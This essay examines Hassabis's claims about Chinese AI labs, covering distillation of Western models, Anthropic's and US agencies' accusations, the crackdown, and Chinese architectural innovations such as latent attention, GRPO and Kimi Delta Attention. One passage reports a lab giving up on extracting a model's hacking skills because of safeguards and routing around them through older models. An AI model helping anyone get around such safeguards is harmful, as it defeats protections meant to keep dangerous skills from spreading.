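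The people who expected this in January 2025 were right about the direction but too optimistic about R1. Companies needed better models, and those took well over a year to arrive. Nvidia was also an odd stock to sell, because open-weight models have to run on chips, and Nvidia earns money from that whoever made the model. Companies that sell access to closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have the most to lose, because a nearly equal model at a fraction of the price would force them to charge less.

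### R1 as an early sign

Hassabis's critics can argue that R1 was the first clear sign of what happened in 2026, and that he dismissed it just before events proved its importance. R1 showed that a Chinese company with about 150 employees could reproduce OpenAI's newest kind of model within months and give it away. Eighteen months later Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3, which DW described as the latest model "to rock financial markets". By November 2026 the lag at release had fallen to about two months on one index, half the lag for R1. An American company that treated R1 as a warning in January 2025 would have been better prepared for this than one that treated it as hype.

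This is a good argument against the word "massive", and it is convincing on the spread of open-weight models. Its weak point is that the trend wasn't steady. The gap widened for most of a year after R1, and the models that narrowed it again came mainly from Moonshot and Zhipu, not DeepSeek. In January 2026, the evidence favored Hassabis.

The 2026 models also did not confirm investors' greatest fear about R1, that size and spending no longer mattered. Kimi K3 is four times as large as V3 and R1, and scaling01 calls it the first open-weight model larger than the original GPT-4. Moonshot came closer to the frontier by building a much larger model, which requires more chips.

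## How much of the catching up rests on Western models' outputs?

Chinese developers have made heavy use of Western models' outputs, and this has probably saved them a lot of computing and research. No one knows how many months it has taken off their lag. The evidence is much stronger for the models of 2026 than for DeepSeek's R1, the model Hassabis was talking about.

Hassabis told Bloomberg in Davos that DeepSeek had relied on Western models and fine-tuned on their outputs, so its work "wasn't sort of de novo", as Stellar Moments quotes him. He may have meant only that some of DeepSeek's training data came from Western models, which is likely. If he meant that DeepSeek couldn't have built R1 without those models, the company's published experiments give good reason to doubt it.

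### How distillation works

Three Google researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, described distillation in 2015 as a way to train a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. In the original method the student learns from all of these probabilities. At each position in the text, training reduces

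L = −Σ p(v) log q(v),

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. L is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match.

A rival that buys access to a closed model usually sees only the token w that the teacher picked, so it reduces −log q(w) instead. If the teacher gives "rose" a probability of 60 per cent and "climbed" 30 per cent, a single answer contains only one of those words. The two quantities are equal when averaged over many answers. The rival can therefore learn the same thing from text alone, but it needs more text.

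The follower sends the teacher many prompts, discards the bad answers and continues training its own model on the rest. Reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before it answers, are especially valuable because the follower's model can learn the intermediate steps as well as the conclusion. That is one reason American companies hide or summarise the traces.

A stronger model can also act as a judge. The follower's model writes several answers to a question, the stronger model grades them, and training makes the highly graded answers more likely. The follower's model learns the judge's standards without copying its sentences. scaling01 thinks this can already count as distillation. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used Claude this way.

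### What it saves, and where it stops

DeepSeek's R1 paper includes a controlled experiment on how much distillation helps. DeepSeek trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B with large-scale *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error. It fine-tuned another copy, along with smaller models, on 800,000 examples prepared with R1.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
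|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen-32B, distilled from R1 | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen-32B, reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| Qwen-14B, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-7B, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen-1.5B, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

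Even the distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat the much larger model trained by reinforcement learning on two of the three tests, but every distilled model scored below R1. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was economical and effective, but that going beyond current limits might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

A model trained on another model's outputs sometimes surpasses it. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the American open model Olmo 3, gives the example of Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet, which was for a time better than the larger Opus. He thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from Opus. He concludes that Chinese models could in principle surpass American ones too. To do so, a Chinese lab would have to add something the American models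 lacked, such as better data or its own reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning also limits the amount of computing that distillation can save. Lambert explains that the model has to learn from its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the computing.

Labs that depend on a rival's releases can react to them quickly. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting data from Claude, and reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

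### The accusations

Soon after R1 came out, OpenAI and Microsoft investigated whether a group linked to DeepSeek had taken data from OpenAI, Fortune reported. A year later, on 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives committee on China. In the memo, quoted by Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs, using new methods to avoid detection.

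On 23 February, Anthropic, which doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, accused three Chinese labs of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Lambert expected DeepSeek's share to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, but thought the other two labs had collected enough to matter.

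Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives far higher numbers. The daily averages below are calculated from its totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
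| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic also accused MiniMax and SenseTime, an older Chinese AI company, but gave no new totals for them. DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July was 80 times its February total, so Lambert's description, "negligible", no longer applies.

These numbers overstate the amount of training data. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges for training, but not necessarily all. If the allegation is true, the gap is also harder to measure, because anyone testing Kimi through Moonshot's service could have been testing Claude without knowing it. Tests on downloaded weights avoid that problem.

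Outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs, and the company competes with the labs it accuses and campaigns for tighter chip controls. Anthropic says it traced the February accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and details that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. These details are fairly specific evidence that the labs collected outputs, but they are much less useful for judging how much the labs' models improved as a result.

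The US government went further than Anthropic. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, and calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy.

The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak support for such a strong claim. The advisory's section on DeepSeek also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek supposedly distilled to train V3 and R1, but those came out in August and September 2025, long after V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but they date the distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, before either American model was available.

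They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. According to scaling01, Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Data from Fable 5 could have improved the last stages of training, but it can't explain most of what the 2.8-trillion-parameter model learned.

### The replies, and DeepSeek's papers

China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). None of the three labs had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the February accusations.

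DeepSeek's researchers answered the earlier charge about R1 during peer review of the R1 paper, Scientific American reported. They told referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that R1's base model had learned from web pages, some of which contain text written by other companies' models.

The distillation that DeepSeek's papers describe is from its own models. To teach V3 to reason, DeepSeek used examples from an early internal version of R1. For tasks such as creative writing, it used answers from its older model V2.5 and had people check them. In written testimony to Congress in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, pointed out that DeepSeek had described using external data to improve R1. But describing the data as external doesn't establish that it came from a Western model.

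The best evidence for DeepSeek's account is R1's forerunner, R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained it from V3's base model by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples, rewarding it mainly for answers a program could check. Its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. The base model may have been trained on some ChatGPT text from the web, as its competitors' models had been, but most of the improvement came afterwards.

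This doesn't rule out smaller borrowings in R1 or larger ones later. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions analysts who compare the words and phrases that different models overuse. Their results suggest that DeepSeek switched at some point from using OpenAI's outputs to using Gemini's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this, because similar hints have linked Anthropic's models to DeepSeek's data.

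### How much does it help?

In the same essay, the most careful public attempt to estimate the benefit, Epoch AI considers whether a lab with a tenth of its rivals' computing power could keep up by inventing better methods, copying published ones or training on rivals' outputs (distillation). It finds distillation the most promising, because the other two help rich labs about as much as poor ones. It guesses that distillation reduces the computing needed for broadly similar ability severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

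That guess rests on a few loosely comparable cases. Distilling R1 into Qwen matched the MATH score of ordinary training with at least hundreds of times less computing, but the saving on GPQA was only several-fold. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of their training text, though distillation was only part of its training. In head-to-head votes, users preferred GPT-5 to OpenAI's smaller GPT-5 mini, which Epoch AI treats as a distilled model, only about 56 per cent of the time. GPT-5 mini does worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge.

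If computing needs fall four- to tenfold a year, as in the estimates SemiAnalysis cited, a threefold saving equals roughly six to ten months of ordinary progress. If distillation saved Chinese labs that much across all of training, their lag without it could be twice Hassabis's estimate. Doubling is probably close to the upper limit, because distillation does little to reduce the computing needed for reinforcement learning.

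Lambert is more sceptical. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens by February, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That could meaningfully improve the later stages of training, since the comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion. But he didn't consider it crucial, or think anyone could easily express its effect in months. Training on another model's outputs sometimes makes a model worse, and working out how to use them is a research problem in itself. At the same number of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the labs collected.

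Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result. Neither Anthropic's September report nor the government's advisory accuses ByteDance. If the ban held, the company that Hassabis considered the most capable in China reached that position without the method he criticised. But Zhang evidently thought distillation would have been faster, and ByteDance has more money and data than the start-ups.

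Methods also spread without anyone copying outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which came from Hassabis's laboratory. A small academic team that knew only its broad design built a similar program within seven months, though the team's program scored about 80 per cent on a standard measure and AlphaFold 2 scored 90. Several labs likewise built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

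Chinese commentators also point out that distillation is common. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls it a widely accepted industry technique, and Anthropic agrees that American labs routinely distil their own models. This is a good reason not to call the technique itself theft, but it does little to counter Hassabis, because a company that distils its own model has already paid to build the original.

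### The crackdown

According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the White House's science office issued a memorandum in April 2026 against what it called industrial-scale distillation by foreign entities "principally based in China". The office's head, Michael Kratsios, argued that distilled products could appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that in July the administration accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology but continued to support open-weight models. According to Fudan University's critique, both houses of Congress were working on bills, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to coordinate their defences.

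Anthropic now blocks suspicious requests, requires proof of identity from some customers and summarises Claude's reasoning. With Fable 5.1 it also made the underlying reasoning harder to extract. In October it said that early results showed a 90 to 99 per cent reduction in the data distillers could collect, according to EconoTimes. A 99 per cent reduction in Alibaba's exchanges would still leave 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1, though the exchanges would be less useful without full reasoning traces.

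Labs that are blocked from distilling one model can also turn to another. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to distil Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to stop distillation completely while companies sell access to their models, and that restricting chips would do far more.

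By late November, Chinese releases were running late. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5 to both chip rules and the distillation crackdown. But the specific forecasts are mostly about computing. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*, summarises a Reuters report in which a source said the new computing restrictions could push GLM-5.5 into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that chip controls and the crackdown together could cause a lag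 of up to nine months.

The short lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October doesn't show that the crackdown failed, because Moonshot had already collected its 23 million exchanges by the end of July. Models trained mostly after the new defences will come out in 2027, when the chip rules will also be slowing Chinese labs. Comparing any slowdown across skills could help to separate the two causes. A shortage of computing power should hold back every skill, whereas a shortage of Western outputs should most affect programming and agent tasks, which the distillation campaigns targeted and where Chinese models are now closest to the frontier.

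## Have Chinese labs innovated beyond the frontier?

Chinese labs have invented methods that researchers in other countries now use, and by 2026 their models led in a few fields. They have not produced anything comparable to the Transformer, which is the standard Hassabis set. But they mostly took published ideas and made them work much better, which his contrast between inventing and copying leaves out.

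### The Transformer standard

Hassabis accepted that Chinese companies could catch up, but he had not seen evidence that they could "innovate something new, like a new transformer", as Gülen quotes him. Although he granted that China had world-class engineering, he said that inventing something was "about 100 times harder than it is to copy it."

The number is a figure of speech, and nobody could measure it. But copying is plausibly easier than inventing, because someone who copies an invention already knows that it works and doesn't have to try all the ideas that failed.

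The Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, changed how language models use earlier text. Previous models were mostly recurrent networks, which processed one token at a time and kept a running summary, so information from early in a text faded. The Transformer can retrieve any earlier token directly, as SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) explains. For each token, it computes a *query*, a *key* and a *value*, which are all lists of numbers. In a step called *attention*, it compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far and averages their values, giving more weight to those whose keys match better. During training, the model can process all the tokens of a text at once, which suits graphics chips and let developers build far larger models. However, it has to compare every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number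 of comparisons.

"Innovating beyond the frontier" can mean inventing a better method, building a model that does something no other model can yet do, or starting a new paradigm that changes how the whole field builds or uses models. Hassabis's example, the Transformer, was a new paradigm, which is the hardest of the three to match.

### Cheaper attention

DeepSeek's best-known inventions make attention more efficient. A model reading a long document has to keep the keys and values of all its tokens in memory for every layer. This *key–value cache* takes up so much memory that it limits how many customers a chip can serve at once.

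In May 2024 DeepSeek introduced *multi-head latent attention*, which compresses each token's keys and values into one short vector. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the model stores only that vector and a small extra key that records the token's position. V3 has 128 attention heads, which search the text in parallel, and each uses keys and values of 128 numbers. An ordinary Transformer of that shape would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores 576, one fifty-seventh as many, with about the same quality. Many Western developers were using a simpler Google method, in which groups of heads share keys and values. With eight groups, that method would store 2,048 numbers per token in each layer of a model this shape.

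Latent attention saves memory, but each token still has to look at every earlier one. DeepSeek addressed that in late 2025 with *sparse attention*, described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). A small, fast component called the lightning indexer gives each earlier token *s* a relevance score for the current token *t*:

I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max(0, qⱼ · kₛ),

where kₛ is a short key for the earlier token, the qⱼ are a few short queries from the current one, and the wⱼ are their weights. The main model then pays attention only to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. At the end of a 128,000-token document, that is about one token in 64. The indexer still looks at everything, but its vectors are short and it calculates at low precision, so it adds little to the cost.

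DeepSeek adapted V3.1 instead of training a new model from scratch. It first trained the indexer to predict which tokens V3.1's full attention would weight most heavily, then trained the model to work with only the tokens the indexer selected. The two steps used about 946 billion tokens, roughly 6 per cent of the number used to train V3. DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality. On Artificial Analysis's long-document test, the sparse model scored four points higher than the one it replaced.

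DeepSeek V4, from April 2026, goes further by merging the stored entries of neighbouring tokens before selecting among them. Some layers instead compress the text much more heavily and use all of the compressed entries. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that with a million tokens of context, V4 Pro needs 27 per cent of V3.2's computation per token and 10 per cent of its cache, even though it uses more parameters per token.

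V4 also changes the *residual connections* that carry information past each layer. ByteDance researchers had published a design called hyper-connections, which widens these connections into several parallel streams and lets the model mix them. DeepSeek found that training with this design often became unstable when it stacked many layers. It therefore required the entries in the mixing table to be non-negative and each row and column to add up to one. Mixing can then move a signal between streams but can't amplify it, however many layers the model has.

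Alibaba's Qwen team won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2025, one of the field's main conferences, for a smaller change to attention. It multiplies the output of attention by learned gates with values between 0 and 1, so the model can ignore what it has retrieved. Ordinary models often direct a large share of their attention to the first token of a text because all of it must be assigned to some token. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026), which combines the Qwen team's method with DeepSeek's, reports that gating reduced this share from 47 per cent to under 5. Gating also allowed faster training without instability.

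### Experts, reinforcement learning and Muon

*DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposed splitting the sub-networks, or "experts", of a mixture-of-experts model into smaller ones and using more of them for each token. A model that picks two of 16 experts has 120 possible combinations. If each expert is split into four and the model picks eight of 64, it has about 4.4 billion combinations for the same amount of computation. Each expert can then specialise more narrowly. DeepSeek also kept some experts active for every token, so that the others would not all have to learn the same common knowledge.

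A 16-billion-parameter model of this kind performed about as well as DeepSeek's conventional 7-billion-parameter model while using about 40 per cent of the computation. DeepSeek trained both on the same two trillion tokens, so the gain came from the design rather than better data.

DeepSeek's contribution to reinforcement learning is an algorithm called *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, which it published in February 2024 and later used to train R1. The standard algorithm until then, OpenAI's PPO, usually needs a second large model to predict how good an answer will be, so that the main model can learn from doing better or worse than expected. GRPO does without the second model. It has the main model answer the same question several times, and compares each answer with the group:

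Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R),

where Rᵢ is the reward for answer *i* and Aᵢ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it. (The original version also divides by the spread of the rewards.) Suppose a model gets two out of eight attempts right, and a right answer earns 1 point. The mean is 0.25, so each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every Aᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing, so developers need questions of the right difficulty.

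DeepSeek's GRPO made reasoning models cheaper to train, but OpenAI had already used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, had also published in November 2024 a smaller-scale recipe for rewarding verifiably correct answers. OpenAI had kept its method secret, and DeepSeek was the first to explain publicly how to turn an ordinary model into one about as good as o1.

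Muon is a clearer case of improving someone else's invention. It is an *optimiser*, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors, and the American researcher Keller Jordan published it in late 2024. Most optimisers adjust each parameter separately, but Muon treats a whole table of parameters as one object and evens out the update, so that the model also learns from weak patterns that a few strong ones would otherwise obscure. Jordan had tested it on small models. In February 2025 Moonshot reported that, with two modifications, it also worked on large ones and needed only about half as much computation as AdamW, the usual choice. Moonshot then used a version of it to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, and DeepSeek adopted Muon for V4.

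### Kimi K3

The most ambitious Chinese design of 2026 is Kimi K3. Moonshot replaced ordinary attention in three of every four layers with *Kimi Delta Attention* (KDA), which it first tried in a smaller model, Kimi Linear, in October 2025.

KDA revives the running summary of recurrent networks in a better form. It stores what it has read in a table S of fixed size, in which a token's key *k* serves to look up its value *v*. The simplest version just adds each new pair to the table:

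Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ.

If a similar key comes up twice, the old and new values blur together, and over a long text the table fills with noise. The *delta rule* instead looks up what the table already returns for the key, Sₜ₋₁kₜ, and corrects only the error:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ − β(Sₜ₋₁kₜ − vₜ)kₜᵀ.

With β = 1 and a key of length one, the table returns exactly vₜ the next time that key is looked up. Gated DeltaNet, which researchers at MIT and Nvidia published in 2024, added a factor that makes old entries fade. Moonshot then made different parts of the table fade at different speeds, so a model can keep some information for a long time while quickly discarding the rest.

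Because the table never grows, only the remaining quarter of the layers need an ordinary cache, which makes the cache about three quarters smaller. SemiAnalysis points out that the saving is smaller in practice, because a company that serves the model has to save copies of the table at intervals, for example every 32,000 tokens, to avoid rereading a conversation from the beginning. Moonshot's *Kimi Linear* report calls the design the first of its kind to beat full attention in fair comparisons, on short texts as well as long ones.

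K3's other new component, Attention Residuals, applies attention, the Transformer's central idea, to the layers of a model. In an ordinary model, each layer adds its output to a running total, which dilutes the contributions of early layers. K3's layers can instead give different weights to different groups of earlier layers. According to SemiAnalysis, this gives the same result as training with 1.25 times as much compute, and slows training across many chips by only 4 per cent.

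Moonshot says in its announcement of K3 (Kimi, 2026) that all the changes together, including better data and a design that uses only 16 of 896 experts at a time, made the model about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2, which came out a year earlier. Patel and colleagues cited estimates that the usual yearly gain is four- to tenfold, so 2.5 would be a normal or even slow year's progress. The comparison is rough, since those estimates may count improvements that Moonshot's figure leaves out. But it suggests that K3's new components helped Moonshot keep pace with the field and weren't a breakthrough in efficiency.

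### Who uses these methods

A method is more convincing evidence of innovation if competitors adopt it, because they have no reason to flatter its inventor.

| Method | Published by | Starting point | Users outside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained experts | DeepSeek, January 2024 | Google's work on mixture of experts | Mistral |
| GRPO | DeepSeek, February 2024 | OpenAI's PPO | Mistral, Allen Institute for AI |
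| Latent attention | DeepSeek, May 2024 | The Transformer's attention | Mistral |
| Muon for large models | Moonshot, February 2025 | Keller Jordan's Muon | Essential AI |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Moonshot, October 2025 | MIT and Nvidia's Gated DeltaNet | Yandex |

The French company Mistral borrowed the most from Chinese labs. Its Large 3, released in December 2025, has nearly the same architecture as DeepSeek V3, and Mistral had already used a version of GRPO to train Magistral, its first reasoning model. The Allen Institute also used a version of GRPO for Olmo 3. Essential AI, an American start-up co-founded by Ashish Vaswani, first author on the Transformer paper, used Muon to train its Rnj-1 model.

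The best independent test of KDA comes from Russia. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes a Yandex-branded model, reports experiments with models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. Replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA raised scores by two to six points in mathematics and by five on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Academics have also begun to build on KDA. *Complex KDA* (2026), with funding from the European Commission and the Swiss National Science Foundation, extends the method, and *Systolic Linear Attention* (2026) tests a version from the open-source library Tokamax on Google's TPU chips.

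All of these users publish their designs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly don't, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude or Gemini uses anything from DeepSeek or Moonshot. They also can't tell whether an American company discovered latent attention, or something better, years earlier and kept it secret. This secrecy makes Chinese labs look more original than they may be, but it also hides part of their influence.

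There is some indirect evidence that the closed labs had innovated more. In December 2025, DeepSeek wrote in its V3.2 paper that closed models were improving faster than open ones and that the gap seemed to be widening. American researchers could use the methods in DeepSeek's papers, while DeepSeek had no such access to their work. However, DeepSeek gave several reasons for the gap, including how little compute open developers used for later training stages, so better American methods are only one possible explanation.

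### Fields where Chinese models led

Chinese models had already led in at least one field when Hassabis spoke. In June 2025 ByteDance's Seedance 1.0 ranked first for video generation on Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard, which is based on people choosing between pairs of clips. It beat Veo 3, from Hassabis's laboratory. But the clips were silent, and Veo 3, unlike Seedance, could also generate matching speech and sound.

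In 2024, the Chinese video platform Kuaishou opened its Kling video generator to users six months before OpenAI released Sora. However, OpenAI had already demonstrated Sora's capabilities that February, before Kling's release.

Chinese language models also had a few firsts. In November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking got the highest score Artificial Analysis had measured on its simulation of telephone customer service. A month later, DeepSeek reported that a special version of V3.2 had reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had announced the same result in July, so DeepSeek was about five months behind, close to Hassabis's estimate of the general gap.

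In 2026 Chinese labs' leads became more important but were often brief. According to SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi-K2.6 model with 1T parameters, attention optimizations* (2026), Moonshot announced on 20 April that Kimi K2.6 had beaten GPT-5.4 on several benchmarks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 three days later. By DeepSeek's own measurements, its V4 model, released the same week, beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests of very long documents. However, Google had introduced a model that could read a million tokens two years earlier.

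Kimi K3 is the best example of a Chinese model moving beyond the frontier. Within hours of its announcement on 16 July, it reached the top of WebDev Arena, where people judge web pages without knowing which model built them. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes this as the first time an open model had beaten every closed one in a blind coding contest. K3's competitors included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then only five weeks old, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then one week old. Voters judged how the pages looked and worked. Building web pages is a narrow skill, but many paying customers want it.

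K3 was also at or near the top in writing *kernels*, the low-level programs that determine how fast a chip can run a model. scaling01 puts it level with Fable 5 on KernelBench, a public test. Moonshot ran its own trial, giving each model up to 24 hours to speed up four kernels. K3 did about as well as Fable 5 and much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. The trial favoured K3 somewhat, because the kernels were for types of attention that Moonshot uses, two of which it had invented. Still, Moonshot says an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel work late in the model's development. Faster kernels let researchers run more experiments on the same chips, which is especially useful to Chinese companies because they have fewer chips.

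K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose, and Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01. These wins are weak evidence of overall ability, but they put K3 ahead of its strongest rivals in particular skills. Kimi K3.1 Pro similarly beat Claude Opus 5.5 by a narrow margin in business software.

In most of these cases, a Chinese model slightly outperformed American models at something they could already do. American labs were first to reach new kinds of ability, most obviously in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 research problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture about the limits of computation open since the late 1970s, according to the computer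 scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. Claude Mythos Preview's advance in hacking was another American first.

If leading in web design counts as innovation for Moonshot, solving open problems has to count for OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone defending China's record could object that American labs solved them first because they had more computing power, not because they were more innovative. That may be partly true, but the same objection would apply to a model as large as K3.

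### New paradigms

Hassabis was right that no Chinese lab had started a new paradigm, and that was still true in December 2026. scaling01 finds only one or two changes in the trend of AI progress over about five years. The first came in the autumn of 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. The second, which is more debatable, came with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, when models became much better at working as agents. Chinese labs followed quickly both times.

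Their most original designs are also still based on the Transformer, which Google created. *DeepSeek-V4* says that the model retains the Transformer architecture. Kimi K3 departs from it further, but every fourth layer still uses full attention, and the parts that replace full attention in the other layers build on research from Europe and the United States.

Their reliance on earlier work is a weak reason to deny that they are innovations, because the Transformer relied on earlier work too. Researchers working in Montreal added attention to recurrent networks in 2014. In 2015, four Chinese researchers at Microsoft's Beijing lab introduced residual connections, without which nobody could train a very deep Transformer. Google then showed that attention could replace recurrence altogether. K3 would have met Hassabis's standard if Moonshot had shown that KDA could fully replace attention.

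### Is the standard fair?

Few Western companies would pass a test that required inventing something comparable to the Transformer. Anthropic had the leading model for much of 2026 without publishing any such invention. OpenAI has a better case because of its reasoning models, but those are Transformers trained in a new way. Hassabis told Bloomberg that AI might need another one to four breakthroughs to reach human-level general intelligence, such as the ability to keep learning after training, which implies that the West hadn't produced the next Transformer either.

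Inventions of this size are also so rare that a few years without one means little. Suppose the West produces one every nine years on average, nine years being the time since 2017, and that Chinese labs are equally inventive. If such inventions arrive at random, the chance that Chinese labs produce none in three years is e^(−3/9), or about 72 per cent. Three years is roughly how long DeepSeek and Moonshot, both founded in 2023, have existed. Alibaba, Tsinghua University and others have worked on AI for much longer, and the chance of producing none over the full nine years is 37 per cent. Even that is far too high to conclude that China can't invent. Hassabis was more careful than many who repeated his claim, saying only that he hadn't yet seen evidence of such invention and that inventing was very difficult.

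He was also judging competitors by his own company's greatest success. In an April 2026 podcast he repeated his claim that Google and DeepMind had produced about 90 per cent of the breakthroughs behind modern AI. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026) found this broadly consistent with the academic record on the field's foundations, but called it "a positioning statement as much as a historical claim." The percentage depends on what one counts as a breakthrough. The Transformer came from Google researchers outside DeepMind, six years before the two groups merged.

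Some Chinese researchers would agree with Hassabis. After he stepped down in August, the news site Huxiu republished *DeepMind往事* (roughly "DeepMind's past", 2026), an essay by Xiao Liangshan, who works at a Chinese AI lab. Xiao admits that Chinese labs are following a path DeepMind opened and that much of their work is a tribute to DeepMind or an imitation of it.

The essay also describes how Google, which invented the Transformer, gained little from it at first. Hassabis had bet on reinforcement learning and thought little of language models, while OpenAI built its GPT series on Google's published design. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had to rush out a competitor and spent the next three years catching up.

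## Is it chips or culture that holds Chinese labs back?

A shortage of computing power is enough to explain why Chinese models trail by months. It may also explain why no Chinese lab has started a new paradigm, but that case is weaker because some of the field's most important ideas needed very few chips. Hassabis blamed a difference in mentality, which is harder to test. DeepSeek's founder partly agreed with him but also complained about chips.

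### What Hassabis said about chips

CNBC asked Hassabis whether limited access to advanced chips explained the lack of Chinese breakthroughs, and he instead called it a "mentality issue", according to Stellar Moments. It also quotes him as describing DeepMind as a "modern-day Bell Labs". Bell Labs was the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, and its scientists invented the transistor.

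The chip explanation in the news coverage came largely from reporters and analysts. investingLive cited analysts who expected American models to pull further ahead because better hardware lets developers test and improve models faster. TechCentral.ie reported a similar prediction. These analysts were forecasting the size of the gap, while Hassabis was explaining the lack of breakthroughs, so both could be right.

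Hassabis has elsewhere treated compute as very important. In an interview with the podcaster Harry Stebbings, reposted as Versolexis' *Why AGI is bigger than the Industrial Revolution*, he said the returns from building larger systems were "still very substantial", though smaller than at first. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* quotes him on the need to "balance serving with training", because the same chips have to do both.

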